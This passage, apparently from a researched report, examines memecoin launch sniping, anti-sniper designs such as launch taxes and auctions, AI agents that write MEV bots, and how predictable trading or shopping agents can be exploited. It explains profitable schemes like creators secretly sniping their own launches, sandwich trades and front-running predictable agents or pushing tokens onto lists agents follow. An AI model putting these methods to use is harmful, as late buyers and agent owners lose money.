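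Clanker has also tried a sniper auction, in which bots bid for the right to make the next trade in a new pool, up to five times per pool. The token's reward recipients get 80% of the payments and Clanker gets 20%. If two equal bots bid nearly 3 ETH for the first trade, the recipients would get about 2.4 ETH and Clanker about 0.6. That money would otherwise have gone to the block producer or stayed with the bot, and the late buyers would still lose 3 ETH. A later version of the auction adds the declining tax.

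### Prices that start high and fall

A pool can also run a Dutch auction, which starts at a price higher than anyone is likely to pay and lowers it until people buy. Buying in the first second means paying the highest price, so speed at the opening has no value.

A launch tax has nearly the same effect on the buyer as a Dutch auction. Clanker's tokens normally start at a price that values the whole supply at $40,000. Clanker points out that with an 80% tax, a sniper pays as if the starting value were $200,000. The extra money goes to whoever collects the tax, whereas in a Dutch auction it goes to the seller.

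In the pool example, the price reached 0.00004 ETH per token after the late buyers bought. If the launch price instead started high and fell over time, snipers who expected this would start buying well above the original 0.00001, because each would worry that another would buy first. Much of their profit would then go to the seller. The late buyers would still pay a high price, and nobody would gain by using more wallets.

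Bidders in a Dutch auction benefit from a good estimate of what other people will pay. Uniswap's *Continuous Clearing Auction* criticises Dutch auctions for encouraging "timing games" that favour professionals. Uniswap has a competing design to promote, but the criticism seems right. A beginner who assumes that the earliest price is the lowest, as it is on pump.fun, would overpay.

### Auctions with one price

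In the simplest launch auction, people submit bids over a period and everyone who gets tokens pays the same price. Blockworks describes a version from Metaplex, a company that makes software for Solana tokens, in which that price is the lowest bid needed to sell the whole supply. A bid that arrives a millisecond early gets no better price. Splitting a bid among many wallets doesn't help either, unless the sale limits how much each person can buy.

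Uniswap's version sells the tokens gradually. Each bidder sets a budget and a maximum price, and the program spreads the budget over the remaining blocks. Everyone who buys in a given block pays the same price. In a 100-block sale, for instance, someone who bid 2 ETH at the start would spend 0.02 ETH per block. If she bid one block late, she would miss 1% of the sale and spend very slightly more in each of the other 99 blocks.

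Bidding hours early can still matter, because the price tends to rise as more bids come in. Uniswap Labs (2025) acknowledges that early bidders tend to get a better average price and presents this as a reason to bid early.

Aztec Network, which is building a privacy-focused layer-2 chain, was the first project to use the design. Unchained reports that 16,741 participants committed 19,388 ETH, worth about $59 million, between 2 and 6 December 2025. They bought 14.95% of the supply, which implies an average valuation of about $395 million for all the tokens, compared with $557 million at the final price. The average buyer therefore paid roughly 29% less than the final price, so early bidders probably did considerably better than those who bid at the end. But the sale ran for about 29,000 Ethereum blocks, so bidding one block earlier gained a buyer almost nothing.

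Uniswap Labs' *Launch Auctions Directly from Uniswap Web App* (2026) reports "no clear instances of sniping or automated price manipulation" in Aztec's auction. The company has an interest in that result, and factors other than the auction's rules may also explain it. Aztec used identity checks, according to Uniswap Labs' *How Aztec Raised $59M With 17,000 Bidders Using Uniswap’s CCA* (2026), which make it harder for one person to pose as many. Buyers also couldn't transfer their tokens until at least 11 February 2026, according to CoinGecko, so nobody could buy and quickly resell. Honest buyers had to accept the same checks and two-month wait.

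One-price auctions also allow a kind of cheating that doesn't depend on speed. The creator can bid through a secret wallet to push up the price, and much of what the wallet pays comes back as sale proceeds. According to a thread on Tim Roughgarden's website about research on such bids, a seller who knows what bidders are willing to pay can gain from fake bids in a rising-price auction for a single item. In a Dutch auction for a single item, a fake bid just ends the sale. With a million tokens for sale, the creator could buy a few and let the sale continue, so a Dutch auction probably wouldn't fully protect against fake bids.

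### The race to sell

If the sniper and the late buyers buy from the example pool in one batch, the sniper gets only 100,000 tokens but can still gain 1.33 ETH by selling first, as the discussion of batch auctions showed. The gain is possible because everyone in the batch pays 0.00002 ETH per token, while the pool's formula sets the price at 0.00004 ETH once all the money is in. Any of the buyers could sell first and take the gain, but a bot is more likely to manage it than a person. In this pool, the gain disappears only if the sales are batched too.

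Fair entry therefore doesn't remove the race to sell. A platform can weaken that race by opening the pool at the price buyers have just paid, as the Solana launchpad Gavel does. Suppose an auction sells 500,000 tokens for 10 ETH, and the platform puts all 10 ETH into a new pool with another 500,000 tokens. The pool then opens at the auction price of 0.00002 ETH per token. A sniper that bought 100,000 tokens in the auction paid 2 ETH. If it sells them all first, it gets only 1.67 ETH, so it loses money unless new buyers have arrived.

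Selling first is still much better than selling last. If the other buyers then sell their 400,000 tokens, they get back 3.33 of the 8 ETH they spent, or 42%, while the sniper recovered 83% of its money.

Aztec's buyers had an even stronger reason to hurry. Aztec Network planned to unlock all the buyers' tokens at the same time and open the pool at the final auction price, which was higher than what the average buyer had paid. The first to sell could profit in ETH even if no new buyers came.

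The Defiant's *Aztec Finally Launches a Token* reported that a day after trading began, the token's price was nearly 50% above its debut but still well below the public sale price. ETH had fallen from about $3,040 at the time of the auction to about $2,055, so a token that kept its full value in ETH would have lost about a third of its value in dollars. A rush to sell may also have pushed the price down.

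Rules can also target the sale. In the original example, a 60% tax on the sniper's sale would cut its 5 ETH to 2 and remove the profit. But a late buyer who changed her mind would pay it too, and sale taxes are easy to abuse. *Why Trick Me* (2023) describes developers who let people trade normally until enough of them have bought, then raise the tax on sales to 100%. Batching sales is less dangerous, but holders would have to wait for the next batch and wouldn't know the price in advance.

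### How many tokens have such rules

At first sight, protective rules look very common. Dedaub found these mechanisms in the programs of tokens it analysed for the week of 23 to 29 November 2026.

| Mechanism | Tokens | Share of tokens analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on trades | 80,567 | 50% |
| Blocklist or approved list | 68,087 | 43% |
| Cap on holdings | 8,968 | 5.6% |
| Cap on trade size | 6,068 | 3.8% |
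| Waiting time between trades | 95 | 0.1% |

Most of these tokens got their rules from a launchpad's template. Two launchpads, Flap and Four.meme, account for 96% of the tokens with a tax mechanism, and Flap alone accounts for 81% of those with a blocklist or approved list. Many of the caps weren't in force. Dedaub found an active cap on trade size in only 948 tokens.

A token tax may also be unrelated to snipers. It may apply to every trade for as long as the token exists, and pay the creator or the holders. Dedaub simulated trades and found a tax above 15% in only four tokens with enough money behind them to trade, but a 30-second launch tax would usually have ended before the simulation.

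The count also misses some real anti-sniper rules. None of the 80,567 tokens came from Clanker, because its launch fee is part of the pool, not the token.

Data from Four.meme give a better idea of how often creators choose protection. In *Names without information*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the platform's 513,647 launches from February to June 2026. Of these, 458,174 used the default template, which has no token tax but lets the creator choose a sliding trading fee that is higher for the first few blocks. Only 13,188 of the default-template launches, or 2.9%, used that option. Another 16,821 tokens used X Mode. Even if all of those had the sliding fee, the two groups together made up less than 6% of all launches.

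In that period, 7.5% of launches used Four.meme's tax templates, but Dedaub found a tax mechanism in 83% of the platform's tokens in November. Creators' habits may have changed over the summer, or the two figures may measure different things.

Cao and colleagues don't compare launches with and without the anti-sniper fee, so their data can't show whether it works. The data do show why someone might want it. In half of their sample, the last buyer of a token had a 30-day return about 36 percentage points lower than the first buyer's, after adjusting for the buyer's experience and purchase size.

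### Why a creator may not want an effective rule

Some creators probably skip the anti-sniper option because they don't know about it, or because they worry that a high fee will scare away ordinary buyers. Others, such as the pump.fun creators whom pineanalytics linked to wallets that sniped the creators' own tokens, have a financial reason to skip it. A rule that stopped every early buyer from profiting would stop these creators too.

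A rule that stops only outsiders would suit creators much better. Meteora offers creators a setting that charges only the minimum fee on a purchase made in the transaction that creates the pool. Meteora says this helps creators who want to acquire tokens at launch "without paying elevated anti-sniper fees". In the example, a creator could then spend 2 ETH untaxed while an 80% tax kept the bots away. If the creator sold before the late buyers, the creator would make the sniper's 3 ETH without competing for it.

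Four.meme's *How it works?* recommends that creators make an initial purchase to "protect your coins from snipers". This prevents a sniper from getting the lowest price, but whether it protects anyone else depends on what the creator does with the tokens. Gafarov's figures imply that most launches on pump.fun include such a purchase.

A creator doesn't need an exemption if the tax goes to the creator. On Clanker, an 80% charge is split into about 67% for the token's reward recipients and about 13% for Clanker. Suppose the creator is the only recipient and secretly buys with 2 ETH at the full rate. About 1.33 ETH comes back as fees. Selling the tokens later brings in 1.22 ETH, so the creator gains 0.55 ETH, while an outside sniper would have lost 0.78 ETH.

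Platforms have mixed interests too, because many earn money when snipers trade. On Elysium, one of Clanker's newer chains, DefiLlama counts the launch surcharge as Clanker's revenue. A surcharge high enough to drive away every sniper would earn the company nothing.

Destroying the proceeds of the tax would at least prevent a creator from getting them back. Virtuals spends its Unicorn tax on buying the launched token, but Blockworks gives conflicting accounts of what happens to the purchased tokens. It reports in its description of Virtuals' revenue that they are destroyed, but in its description of the tax that they go to the team's wallet gradually over nine months, after a three-month wait. If the second account is correct, a team that sniped its own launch would eventually get much of its tax back in tokens, though this would take up to a year and the tokens' value could change in the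 meantime.

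## AI agents as builders of sniping bots and as their targets

Sniping takes very little intelligence. A bot that buys every new token as soon as its pool opens follows a simple rule, and programmers wrote such bots before language models could trade. AI could still change who builds the bots, how well they work and who buys after them.

### Why a language model is too slow for the race

A language model writes its answer one short piece of text at a time, and each piece requires another run through the model. Models that reason before answering may write thousands of pieces before reaching a decision. A model that writes 200 pieces a second would write 40, or a sentence or two, in the 200 milliseconds between blocks on Base, and its order would still have to travel to the sequencer.

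A trading agent may also need time to look things up. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) measured how long an agent took to find similar situations in its own past. Comparing memories as text took about 3.1 seconds per search, or roughly 15 blocks on Base. Comparing them as lists of market indicators took 0.006 seconds and made the agent's predictions more accurate. The agent must still take time to decide what to do with the result. In Gafarov's simulation of a simple buying rule on pump.fun, one extra second turned a tiny average gain into a loss of 9.9%.

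*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), which introduced a test of high-frequency trading by language models, treats speed and quality as a trade-off, with the best balance depending on the task. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, suggests training a small model to imitate a large one, or having a fast component make routine decisions and pass hard ones to a slower component. At a token launch, the fast component would do the buying, which an ordinary program could do just as well.

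### Writing the bot in advance

Most of the slow work can happen before a launch. An AI agent has hours or days to write the bot, repair it when an exchange changes its software, decide what kinds of token it should buy and adapt it to new chains.

*EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can program trading bots. Its system builds bots that earn maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. A coordinating agent directs three others. One writes the code that finds opportunities, another writes the code that calculates the trades, and the third tests the bot on a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a past block. If a trade fails or loses money, the coordinator sends the problem back to the agent responsible. The agents continue until the bot makes a profit in at least one past case.

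The agents use GPT-5.4, but the finished bot runs without a model. On Base, even the slower of two tested strategies planned nine out of ten trades within 23 milliseconds.

The tests covered more than 1.5 million past blocks on each of Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain. The agents first rebuilt six strategies from published research, and human experts checked the code. The agents then produced five new variants, which brought in 1.02 to 15.97 times as much revenue as the originals. Model costs were under $60.

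This table adds up the Ethereum revenue for the three kinds of liquidity pool in the tests.

| Strategy | Original (ETH) | New variant (ETH) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade back after one large trade moves the price | 4,814 | 39,650 | 8.24 |
| Add liquidity briefly around one trade | 49,986 | 51,068 | 1.02 |
| Sandwich several trades together | 912 | 14,560 | 15.97 |
| Sandwich one trade and also add liquidity | 906 | 2,183 | 2.41 |
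| Add liquidity briefly around several trades | 3,247 | 24,797 | 7.64 |

All five variants keep the original sequence of trades but search more thoroughly for the most profitable size. In one past case, someone's large sale had pushed down the price of ETH in a pool. The original strategy tried a short list of sizes, spent about $238,000 buying ETH there and made 9.8 ETH. The variant spent about $1.9 million and made 71.3 ETH. The agents adapted the search method from another strategy in a code repository, which is useful engineering but far from inventing a new kind of trade.

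The agents also misapplied the search method, which assumes that profit rises to a single peak as the trade gets bigger and then falls. But when a bot adds liquidity around several trades in a constant-product pool, profit rises and levels off. The search stopped too early, and the variant earned about a third less than the original in those pools.

Moving a strategy from Ethereum to BNB Smart Chain took at most 2.4 hours. Wen and colleagues describe a "vacuum period" after a new chain opens, when profits are high and there are few competitors. They cite research that found MEV bots on the chain zkSync within a month of its release to developers. An agent that can move a strategy in an afternoon would be very valuable to a trader whose competitors lacked one, but the vacuum period might shrink to an afternoon if every trader had one.

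### What replaying old blocks leaves out

Wen and colleagues present their revenue figures as upper bounds because they assume that the bot has unlimited capital, faces no rivals and pays nothing to block producers. In a real contest, other bots would have bid for the 71.3 ETH, and bidding between two equal bots would have passed nearly all of it to block producers. The bot would also have needed an average of 4,259 ETH in capital for each trade that made at least 10 ETH using the new version of the one-trade liquidity strategy.

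Some comparisons between variants and originals are also uneven. In constant-product pools, the original one-trade liquidity strategy started from 4.7 million candidate trades and the variant from 27 million, so better sizing may not explain the whole difference in results.

Launch sniping is not among these strategies, and it would be harder to test this way. In a replayed sandwich attack, the victim's order is on record with its price limit, so the test can check whether the order would still go through. A sniper's profit depends on people who haven't yet decided to buy. If a test inserts a 2 ETH snipe into the opening of the earlier example pool, the price rises by 44% before anyone else buys. The old record can't show how many of the later buyers would still have bought at the higher price. An agent that improved its sniping bot on such replays could therefore rely on buyers whom its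 own purchase would have driven away.

The programming skill probably does carry over, because a basic sniping bot is simpler than most of the bots in these tests.

### Do cheaper bots spread the gains?

Sniping was already easy to start. For *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026), Zheng, Lo and colleagues collected 586 public code repositories for Solana bots, all created by June 2025. People who don't want to run code can use a service such as Trojan, which offers automated sniping through the messaging app Telegram.

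Free code still needs maintenance. Zheng and colleagues found that more than 30% of the outside software components in these repositories were over a year behind the latest version. An agent could do much of this upkeep, and some products now let users skip the code entirely. In *Automating the Pump.fun hunt*, the crypto payments company MoonPay describes an add-on that lets Anthropic's model Claude watch for new pump.fun tokens and trade them. MoonPay also warns in the guide that most of these tokens become worthless within minutes.

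Wen and colleagues argue that automatic bot-building could help in "democratizing MEV". A few expert teams now take most of the revenue, partly because the code is hard to write. If agents wrote the code, smaller traders could compete, and the organisations that govern blockchain projects could collect the revenue for their treasuries.

The opposing argument is that cheap bots only add competitors for the same prize. In Capponi and Zhu's lottery model, two equal bots competing for 3 ETH expect to keep 1.5 ETH in total, while ten expect to keep only 0.3 ETH in total. Ten bots spread the gains more widely, but they spend most of the 3 ETH on competing. The late buyers lose 3 ETH in either case.

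Luo and colleagues provide some support for treating the prize as fixed. Across 6,000 memecoins, tokens with and without sniper bots had largely similar peak returns and took about as long to crash. They conclude that the bots mainly move profit from slower traders to faster ones. But the comparison doesn't show what would have happened to the same tokens without snipers.

Wen and colleagues' argument also depends on code being the main thing holding small traders back. Zheng and colleagues found that, among Solana addresses that behaved like MEV bots, 62.3% of those using proprietary pools such as HumidiFi made a profit, three times the rate among the rest. The pools may not have caused the difference, but the finding suggests that a bot's profits depend on where it trades as well as on the quality of its code. On Arbitrum, a small trader complained that better software couldn't make up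 for Wintermute's capital. Large firms can use coding agents too, so cheaper code is likely to help small traders less than Wen and colleagues hope.

Cheaper bots could also increase the total amount snipers make. If a bot costs almost nothing to build and maintain, it may be worth sniping launches that were previously too small. Buyers at those launches would then start losing money to snipers.

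To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to study the same market before and after cheap agent tools arrived, and ideally compare it with a similar market without them. If the gains spread to more snipers, the biggest snipers' share of the profit should fall while total profit after costs stays about the same. If the tools only add competitors, total profit should fall as fees and failed transactions take a larger share of late buyers' losses. A rise in late buyers' total losses, at a similar level of trading, would suggest that snipers were reaching new victims.

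Such a study would have to count owners instead of wallets. *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026) identified 1,012 persistent rings of wallets. If that number later rose, it could mean that more people had started sniping, or that existing snipers had split their money among more rings.

Figures on how many traders make money can mislead as well. Loke, writing for CoinGecko, reports that the share of pump.fun traders with a profit for the month rose from 30.1% in June 2025 to 73.3% in April 2026. But the figures cover only traders who had sold their tokens, and Gafarov found that late buyers' losses were mostly in tokens they never sold. Most of the profits were also small. Loke's figures don't separate AI agents from other traders, so they can't show whether AI contributed to the change.

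### What AI agents have earned from new tokens

The largest live record comes from DX Terminal Pro, a trading competition held on Base in February and March 2026 and described in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). Users put real ETH into 3,505 accounts, each managed by an AI agent, and the agents traded 12 newly launched memecoins for 21 days. All the agents used the same Qwen model. Users could set preferences and write strategies, but they couldn't choose individual purchases or sales.

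Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that the median user account ended with about 49% of its starting value and that only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Yet users together withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited, so the successful accounts must have been unusually large or have made big gains.

Fees explain a good part of the overall shortfall. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, or about $460,000 on roughly $20 million of trading. At about $2,000 per ETH, that is 230 ETH, more than half of the 395 ETH that users didn't withdraw.

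Each agent made a decision about once every five minutes, and only agents could trade, so no outside bot could buy ahead of them. The results therefore show how language-model agents fared as ordinary buyers of new tokens, trading mostly against copies of themselves, rather than how they would fare at sniping. With no outside buyers and a fee on every trade, the agents could hardly have made money as a group.

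The instructions users gave their agents seem to have mattered. Users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who simply asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. But better traders may also write better instructions, so the instructions may not have caused the difference.

Barton and colleagues' second group of agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. The agents used mostly simulated money and had a trading loss of about $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July 2026. Over four days in August, they made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for similar small traders on the same exchange.

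Barton and colleagues gave three models the same 416 past market situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although the full run cost $8.25 with one Qwen model and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5.

AI agents did better in other tests. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that some made money in live crypto and stock trading. In one experiment in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), which disguised the market data, eight agents using Claude Opus 5.5 earned 20.9% on average, and eight using GPT-5.6 Sol earned 2.5%. So the choice of model can matter when an agent has time to think. Neither test involved token launches or competition on speed.

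*Hour-Aware Adaptive Risk Management for Autonomous Memecoin Trading on Solana DEXs* (Kamat, 2026) reports a small profit from an automated system tested for 15 days with simulated purchases. The system gained an average of 0.62% per trade over 190 trades, but it would have lost money without the best three. It chose tokens by preset signals and thresholds, so it is closer to an ordinary bot than to a language-model agent.

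Some large profits attributed to AI trading bots may have little to do with AI. In October 2024, ForkLog reported that a self-described AI bot had made about $129,500 on ten memecoins in five hours. Commenters alleged that it was disguised insider trading. The profits alone don't show whether AI was responsible, because a person with advance knowledge of the launches could have made the same trades.

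None of these records shows an AI agent making real money by sniping launches in 2026, but such agents might be hard to spot. If an agent writes a bot that does the trading, the blockchain records the same kind of transaction as it would for a bot that a person wrote.

### Agents as targets

AI agents may become much more common among the buyers who come after the snipers. In *Who's trading your crypto?*, Ang (2026) quotes Alex Svanevik, the head of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, who expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028. If an agent follows a fixed policy, other traders can learn and exploit it.

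*When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that exploits price differences between blockchains. It checks prices at regular intervals and trades a fixed amount whenever the gap is big enough. An observer can learn this pattern from the agent's public transactions and buy just before the agent does. If the agent moves its money between chains, the transfer also reveals its plans. The paper cites an average of 242 seconds for arbitrage that relies on such transfers, which gives an attacker plenty of time to buy first on the destination chain.

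Ye and colleagues simulated an attacker trying to predict the trades of a simple rule-based agent. The attacker looked at the agent's last 20 trades and guessed when and on which route it would trade next. The attacker was right every time when the agent followed its rule exactly. The researchers then added random variation to the agent's timing, trade size and route, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's accuracy fell to 54.2% at a setting of 0.4 and 29.3% at 0.6.

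Ye and colleagues conclude that moderate randomisation, between those two settings, cuts exposure by more than half with only a modest loss of profit, but at 0.4 the reduction is slightly under half. More importantly, the simulation measured how often the attacker guessed correctly, not how much money the agent lost.

From 23,000 real trades, they calculated that ETH prices differed by an average of 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum, based on only 28 minutes of trading, and by 0.013% between Arbitrum and Base. These data show small price gaps for an agent to exploit, but don't show anyone attacking an AI agent.

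In token sniping, a predictable agent would remove the sniper's main risk, which is that no late buyers come. A sniper who knows that an agent will soon spend 8 ETH in the example pool can count on the 3 ETH profit, much as a sandwich attacker can. Sending the order privately wouldn't protect the agent, because the sniper can predict the order without seeing it. A price limit would shrink the profit, as it does in a sandwich attack, but wouldn't remove it if the sniper could work out the limit.

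Randomisation may also protect a buyer of new tokens less than the simulation suggests. If an agent spent its 8 ETH in a pool picked at random from ten like the one in the example, a sniper could put 2 ETH into each. It would make 3 ETH in the pool the agent chose and sell its tokens back in the other nine, losing about 0.1 ETH in trading fees at 0.3% per trade, plus the transaction fees. The sniper would keep nearly the whole gain without having to guess the agent's choice. It would need 20 ETH of capital, and it could lose much more if creators emptied some of the pools.

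Real language-model agents are less consistent than the fixed rule in the simulation. When Barton and colleagues gave models the same situation several times and required them to trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. An attacker would struggle to predict one agent's next trade from a single snapshot of the market.

A crowd of AI agents can be much easier to predict than a single agent. In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within a single hour. They didn't communicate, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Barton and colleagues say the agents' shared model and similar instructions probably strengthened the effect. Anyone could also read the agents' settings and active strategies on the blockchain.

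The information displayed to agents can also influence their choices. The agents trading perpetual futures were shown a short list of the assets with the biggest recent gains, and they chose the third and last asset on it about 1.75 times as often as they would have if the list had stopped just above it. In a thinly traded market, somebody could buy enough of an asset to push it onto such a list and then sell to the agents that followed. Barton and colleagues also describe a test that shuffled token names among the same market data. The models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when they cited the data to explain their choices. A token's creator could exploit that bias for free by choosing an animal name.

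Ordinary bots already have similar weaknesses. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) notes that several pump.fun bots can use the number of comments or holders as a signal to buy, while other services coordinate wallets to produce such signals artificially. Unlike a simple filter, an AI agent might notice that the comments look fake. But someone who knows what the agent looks for can fake that too, much as the operators of bait tokens faked trading activity to attract bots. As Alqithami points out, nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction once it is final, so an owner who discovers the trick afterwards can't undo the purchase.

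Agents that buy together may also sell together. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, typically 9.5 seconds apart. Outside bots couldn't trade in that competition, but in an open market, a bot that recognised the pattern after the first few sales could have sold before almost all the rest.

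## Whether speed pays in other markets where AI agents trade

At a token launch, a fast program can profit at the expense of slower buyers. To infer that AI agents will cause similar harm in other markets, one has to accept five premises:

1. The market rewards whoever is first.
2. The price can't adjust before the first trade.
3. Slower parties can't avoid the loss.
4. AI agents find the speed advantage and use it without anyone telling them to.
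5. The harm grows as more agents take part.

The first three depend mostly on a market's rules, so they can hold where no AI trades at all.

### Where being first pays

At a token launch, a sniper needs speed to profit, but speed doesn't guarantee a profit, because late buyers may never come.

Stock exchanges reward speed more reliably, because a trader who takes an outdated offer usually knows straight away roughly what the shares are worth.

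Ticket sellers who serve customers in order of arrival reward speed too. Suppose a venue sells 1,000 tickets at $50 each, and at least 1,000 fans would pay $150. A bot that buys 100 tickets can resell them for a profit of $10,000, before fees.

However, the reward for speed comes from a rule that the seller can change. If the venue collected requests for a day and then drew names at random, arriving first would give no advantage. The bot's owner would want to enter under many names instead, much as token snipers use many wallets to get around purchase caps.

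A speed advantage also requires a price that stays fixed until somebody trades. A liquidity pool opens at the price its creator chose, however many people are waiting, and the ticket stays at $50 because the seller chooses to keep it there. A firm on a stock exchange can change its offer at any time, but the fastest trader can arrive microseconds before the change.

Sellers could let the price adjust before fast buyers can profit from reselling. Launch taxes and Dutch auctions do this for tokens, and a venue could auction its seats. A band may accept less money, though, so that ordinary fans can attend. An auction would stop the reseller, but fans would then pay the band roughly $150.

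The claim that slower parties can't avoid the loss is the least certain, even for token launches, because nobody has to buy a memecoin. But buyers can't tell who will sell before them, and on pump.fun they kept buying even though late buyers lost money on average. Trading firms on stock exchanges can pass the cost on to investors. A fan who wants to see a particular band can only pay the reseller or stay at home, which may be why some countries have laws aimed specifically at ticket bots. Someone can still use a resold ticket to see the concert, whereas most sniped tokens have no use except resale.

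### Shopping agents that take the first offer

When AI agents buy from other AI agents, speed can pay even if the market has no rule that favours it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which each customer, restaurant and contractor has its own AI agent. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, questions some of the restaurants, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

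The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. An order that met all her requirements was worth twice the average price of the items she wanted, and any other order was worth zero. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right order at $10 gains her $12. If she required live music and the restaurant has none, the same plate loses her $10.

When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score. So these agents could make good purchases when the search was easy.

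Assistants still favored the proposal that arrived first, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. They rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, larger than any other competitive factor they measured.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first proposal in some tests. GPT-4.1 was the least biased. In the contractor tests, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage that falls outside the headline range.

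A business's place in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their position in the list, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the last one 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. A model can therefore show little bias toward list position and still take the first offer that arrives, apparently because it accepts that offer before comparing the others.

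The first proposal's advantage comes from how the buying agent chooses. The marketplace gives that proposal no priority, and the agent could wait for more.

Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more by answering faster than by improving what they sell, which could start an arms race in response times. Their experiments don't show such a race, because the agents didn't learn from one sale to the next. They also don't directly show how much customers lose when agents take the first offer. If the competing offers were equally good, like the identical businesses in the search test, an agent lost nothing by doing so.

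Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence that accepting early offers hurts customers. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that longer lists bring in more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers the agents then accept. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's customers lost the least even though it was among the models most biased towards first proposals.

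This problem looks much easier to fix than sniping at a token launch, where a late buyer can't undo a snipe by being more patient. A developer could make the assistant wait for several offers, or the marketplace could hold all offers for a few seconds and deliver them together, as a batch auction does with orders.

### Whether newer models have the same habit

The models in Magentic Marketplace date from 2025 or earlier, and later tests give a mixed picture.

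*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotel rooms, then repeated every choice with the order swapped. A model that ignores order should pick the first-listed room half the time. Five small models with freely downloadable weights picked it between 88% and 100% of the time, almost regardless of what the rooms were like. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed below 81%, and nearly all responded to price. Several Qwen3 models favored the second room, choosing the first only about 20% of the time.

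This is encouraging, but the models saw all the rooms at once. In Magentic Marketplace, offers arrived one after another and the agent could stop at any point. Kireyev didn't test agents that work over several steps, so a model that does well on PriceBench might still buy from the first seller that answers. The results suggest that delivering offers together would remove much of the advantage of answering first when the buyer uses one of the better models.

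Other tests find that order strongly affects what an agent chooses, even when the agent can see every option. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit from October, measures marketing cues by how much more an AI shopper will pay for a product that has them. It reports a strong primacy bias, a tendency to favour whatever comes first.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models eight products in two rows. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so even a careful test of one version may not predict how the next will behave.

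Going first can also matter in bargaining, where it means naming a price first. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the final price of a camera was generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and lower on average when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in an auction influenced even traders on the opposite side, who didn't have to beat it.

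Bansal and colleagues suggested that taking the first proposal might reflect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions over time. But training can change similar habits. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent faced three buyers with nearly identical opening bids, pursued the one who bid slightly more, and captured 1.5% of the available gain. After training, the agent first asked all three to pay its list price, found out which one would go higher, and captured 84.7%. One example doesn't show how reliably training works, but it makes a permanent defect seem less likely.

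None of these newer studies repeats the test in which competing offers arrive one by one, so it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still accept the first one.

### What prediction markets did about fast traders

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, typically $1, if some event happens. On Polymarket, traders can bet on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over the next 5 or 15 minutes.

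Suppose bitcoin jumps on a large exchange, making a Polymarket contract on "up" worth 60 cents while someone is still offering one for 50. The fastest bot buys it. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, describes bots that bought when the odds were near even and sold moments later, once Polymarket's prices had caught up. This resembles sniping on a stock exchange more than sniping a token launch, because the loser is whoever posted the outdated offer.

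Polymarket changed its rules several times in 2026. The January change comes from Chepkova and the rest from Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 January | A fee for accepting existing offers in 15-minute crypto markets, up to about 3.15% |
| 7 August | Crypto up-or-down contracts settle on an average price over 30 or 60 seconds instead of a single price |
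| 14 August | The average for 5-minute contracts lengthens from 30 to 60 seconds |
| 17 August | The delay on orders that accept existing crypto offers falls from 250 to 50 milliseconds |
| 4 September | The same delay rises to 150 milliseconds |

The January fee was highest when the odds were near even, which is when the bots were most active. On a 50-cent contract, the 3.15% fee came to about 1.6 cents. That would deter a bot that expected to gain one cent, but not one that had spotted the 10-cent gain in the example.

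Polymarket delays an order that would accept an existing offer, which gives the seller time to withdraw the offer. The buyer can't cancel during the delay, so the seller can withdraw if the price rises and leave the offer in place if it falls. The rule therefore protects the people who post offers, often professionals, and can slightly disadvantage an ordinary customer who accepts one.

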